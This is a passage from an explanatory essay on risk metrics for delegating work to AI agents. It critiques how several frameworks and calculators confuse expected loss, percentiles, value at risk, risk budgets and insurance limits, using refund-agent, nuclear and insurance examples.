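Two limits would no longer be met in the last column, where the expected loss of $6,150 is above $5,000 and the expected shortfall of $44,000 is almost three times its limit. Both now come mostly or partly from the loop, which the restriction doesn't affect. The retailer could halve the cost of a loop by cutting off access within one day instead of two.

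Value at risk changes most erratically. With no safeguard, it stays near $5,500 if the rare events become a tenth as likely, but jumps to about $43,000 if they become ten times as likely, because their combined probability then just exceeds 5%.

### Percentiles presented as worst cases

Published guidance sometimes treats one of these measures as another. Many of the clearest examples come from Gooen's site, partly because it shows enough of its working for readers to check. The site's *Experimental* page warns that the interactive tools haven't been fully validated.

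The site's *Delegation Risk Calculator* includes an example similar to the refund agent. A customer support bot has an expected loss of $195 a month against a budget of $500, which the page describes as "well within tolerance." But $50 of the $195 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a data leak that costs $50,000. One leak would use up 100 months of budget. Whether the company can tolerate that depends on its reserves, which the calculation leaves out.

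A more elaborate tool, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator*, runs 10,000 simulations and reports the 95th percentile as a "worst-case realistic scenario (1-in-20 months)". Its default example has three harm modes, with monthly chances of 5%, 1% and 8%. The expected loss is $222 and the 95th percentile is $557.

The $557 isn't a one-in-20 month, even if one accepts a percentile as a worst case. In each run, the code draws a probability and a damage for each harm mode and multiplies them. It never simulates whether the harm happens. The 10,000 results are therefore 10,000 guesses at the expected loss, and their spread reflects uncertainty about the inputs. Actual months look quite different:

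| | Calculator's figure | Actual monthly losses, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $222 | $222 |
| Median | $166 | $0 |
| 95th percentile | $557 | About $1,100 |
| Chance of staying within $500 | 93.4% | About 90% |

About 86.5% of months cost nothing, since 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.92 = 0.865. One month in 200 has a security failure that costs more than $5,000, nine times the supposed worst case. The method would do even worse for the refund agent. If the retailer entered its probabilities and costs as fixed numbers, every simulation would return $5,700, which would also be the 95th percentile. To correct the tool, the code would have to draw whether each harm occurs and add the damage only if it does.

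*Cross-Domain Benchmarks* describes value at risk as the "maximum loss at confidence level over time horizon", but losses can exceed it. In the paper's own example, the 95% value at risk is $5,000 and the expected shortfall is $15,000, so losses above the value at risk average three times that amount. The paper's code also multiplies value at risk by the length of the period. For the refund agent without safeguards, that would turn $5,500 a month into $66,000 a year. The true yearly figure is about $86,000, because the chance of a loop rises from 0.5% in a month to almost 6% in a year, which is more than the 5% that a 95% value at risk excludes.

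### A budget of $100 for a catastrophe

Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Reference* suggests yearly risk budgets for different systems. An internal tool gets $50,000 to $100,000, a financial system $1,000 to $10,000, and a system with "catastrophic potential" $0 to $100. These are budgets for expected harm, by the site's own definition. The last row looks extremely strict, and that is presumably the intention. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, a budget of $100 permits it with a yearly probability of

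$100 / $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 10 million

Nobody could check whether a system meets this standard by watching it run, because the rule used for clean tests would require about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, counted across all copies of the system. An analyst who wants the system approved can estimate the odds at one in 20 million, and no operating record could show that the estimate was wrong. The budget also treats a $1 billion catastrophe at these odds the same as a $1,000 mistake every ten years. A budget of $0 would rule out any system with any chance of loss.

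The site's own page on *Nuclear Safety* describes a better approach, from aviation. Regulators there set a maximum probability for each level of severity:

| Severity of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |

A manufacturer can't offset a higher chance of a crash by having fewer minor faults. But crash probabilities are just as hard to verify by testing, as Butler and Finelli found, so setting a limit still leaves the problem of showing that a system meets it. For an agent, that usually means removing the access that would make the catastrophe possible.

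The word "exposure" causes similar trouble. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade*, a company's board accepts $5 million of "total delegation exposure", which the page defines as the maximum expected harm. The company then divides it down the hierarchy like a spending budget, until each of 200 employees has $3,000. An employee with a 1% chance of losing $300,000 has an expected loss of $3,000 and is therefore within that limit, but a manager could easily take the limit to mean that no employee can lose more than $3,000.

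Worst-case and expected loss are easier to keep apart in a table with a column for each, as in *Trust Calculations in Organizations*. In its café example, the manager has access to $50,000, and the expected loss from theft is $100 a month. Splitting the job between two people would halve the largest loss one person could cause and cut the expected loss from all management failures from $250 a month to $180, but it would cost $40,000 a year. *Trust Calculations in Organizations* rejects the split based on expected loss alone. Considering worst-case loss leads to the same conclusion in this example, because $40,000 a year is too much to pay to reduce a rare loss by $25,000.

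### A software assistant and a nuclear plant

*Delegation Risk* compares its research assistant with a nuclear plant by expected loss alone, as described near the beginning. Besides the slip in the assistant's total, the plant's figure has a problem. It assumes a target of one core accident in a million years. *Nuclear Safety* gives the American goal as below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, with actual performance around one in 100,000, and *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* also gives one in 10,000 as the regulator's benchmark. With damage of $10 billion, the expected loss changes a great deal:

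| Chance of a core accident per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (used in the comparison) | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (actual performance) | $100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (American goal) | $1,000,000 |

The refund agent's expected loss without safeguards is $68,400 a year, which is almost seven times that of a plant in the first row and about one-fifteenth that of a plant in the last. Neither comparison is much help in deciding how to regulate plants or refund agents, because the plant's largest loss is more than 3,000 times the retailer's and falls largely on people who never agreed to bear it.

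Nuclear regulators also set separate goals for core damage and for a large early release of radioactivity. The goal for a large early release is below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the goal for core damage. If the core is damaged but the containment building stays intact, the accident is very expensive but does much less harm to the plant's neighbours.

### What an insurance limit measures

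An insurance limit is the most the insurer will pay, which is neither the expected loss nor the largest possible loss. In *The Insurer's Dilemma*, Alice's expected loss is $20,000 a year and her policy's cap is $500,000, 25 times as much. If the retailer bought a policy with a $2 million limit, entering that limit in its risk table as the expected monthly loss from disclosure would overstate the loss by a factor of more than 1,300. Entering it as the worst case would understate the worst case by $1 million.

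In Brown's example, a company has a $20 million limit, a 34% chance of losing at least that much over three years, and a 20% chance of losing at least $100 million. If the larger loss came from one incident, the company would have to cover at least $80 million itself. Court awards can also exceed a policy's limit, and *Excess Verdict Insurance* reports that such awards are increasingly common in severe liability cases, such as those over wrongful deaths.

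FAIR Institute's *How to Delegate Risk* describes two data centres that could lose up to $10 million and $5 million in a year. Together they have a 90% chance of losing no more than $2.5 million. Their managers buy a policy that pays at most $2 million and conclude that they have covered the risk prudently. That may well be right for nine years out of ten, but in the worst year the company would still bear $13 million of a $15 million loss.

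Premiums come closer to measuring expected loss. Delegation Risk Framework's *Fidelity Insurance* considers a policy that covers up to $1 million of theft by an employee for $5,000 a year, and infers that the market expects losses of about $5,000. But the page's own pricing formula adds 20% to 30% for expenses, so expected claims are nearer $4,000. Expected losses may be higher than expected claims, because the deductible and exclusions leave some losses uncovered.

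Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that cyber policies often cap losses from AI at far less than the policy's overall limit. Suppose the retailer's $2 million policy has a sub-limit of $250,000 for such losses. Ignoring the deductible, a $3 million disclosure would leave the retailer to cover $2.75 million, more than five times its reserves. With the restriction on records, the same policy would cover a $30,000 disclosure in full.
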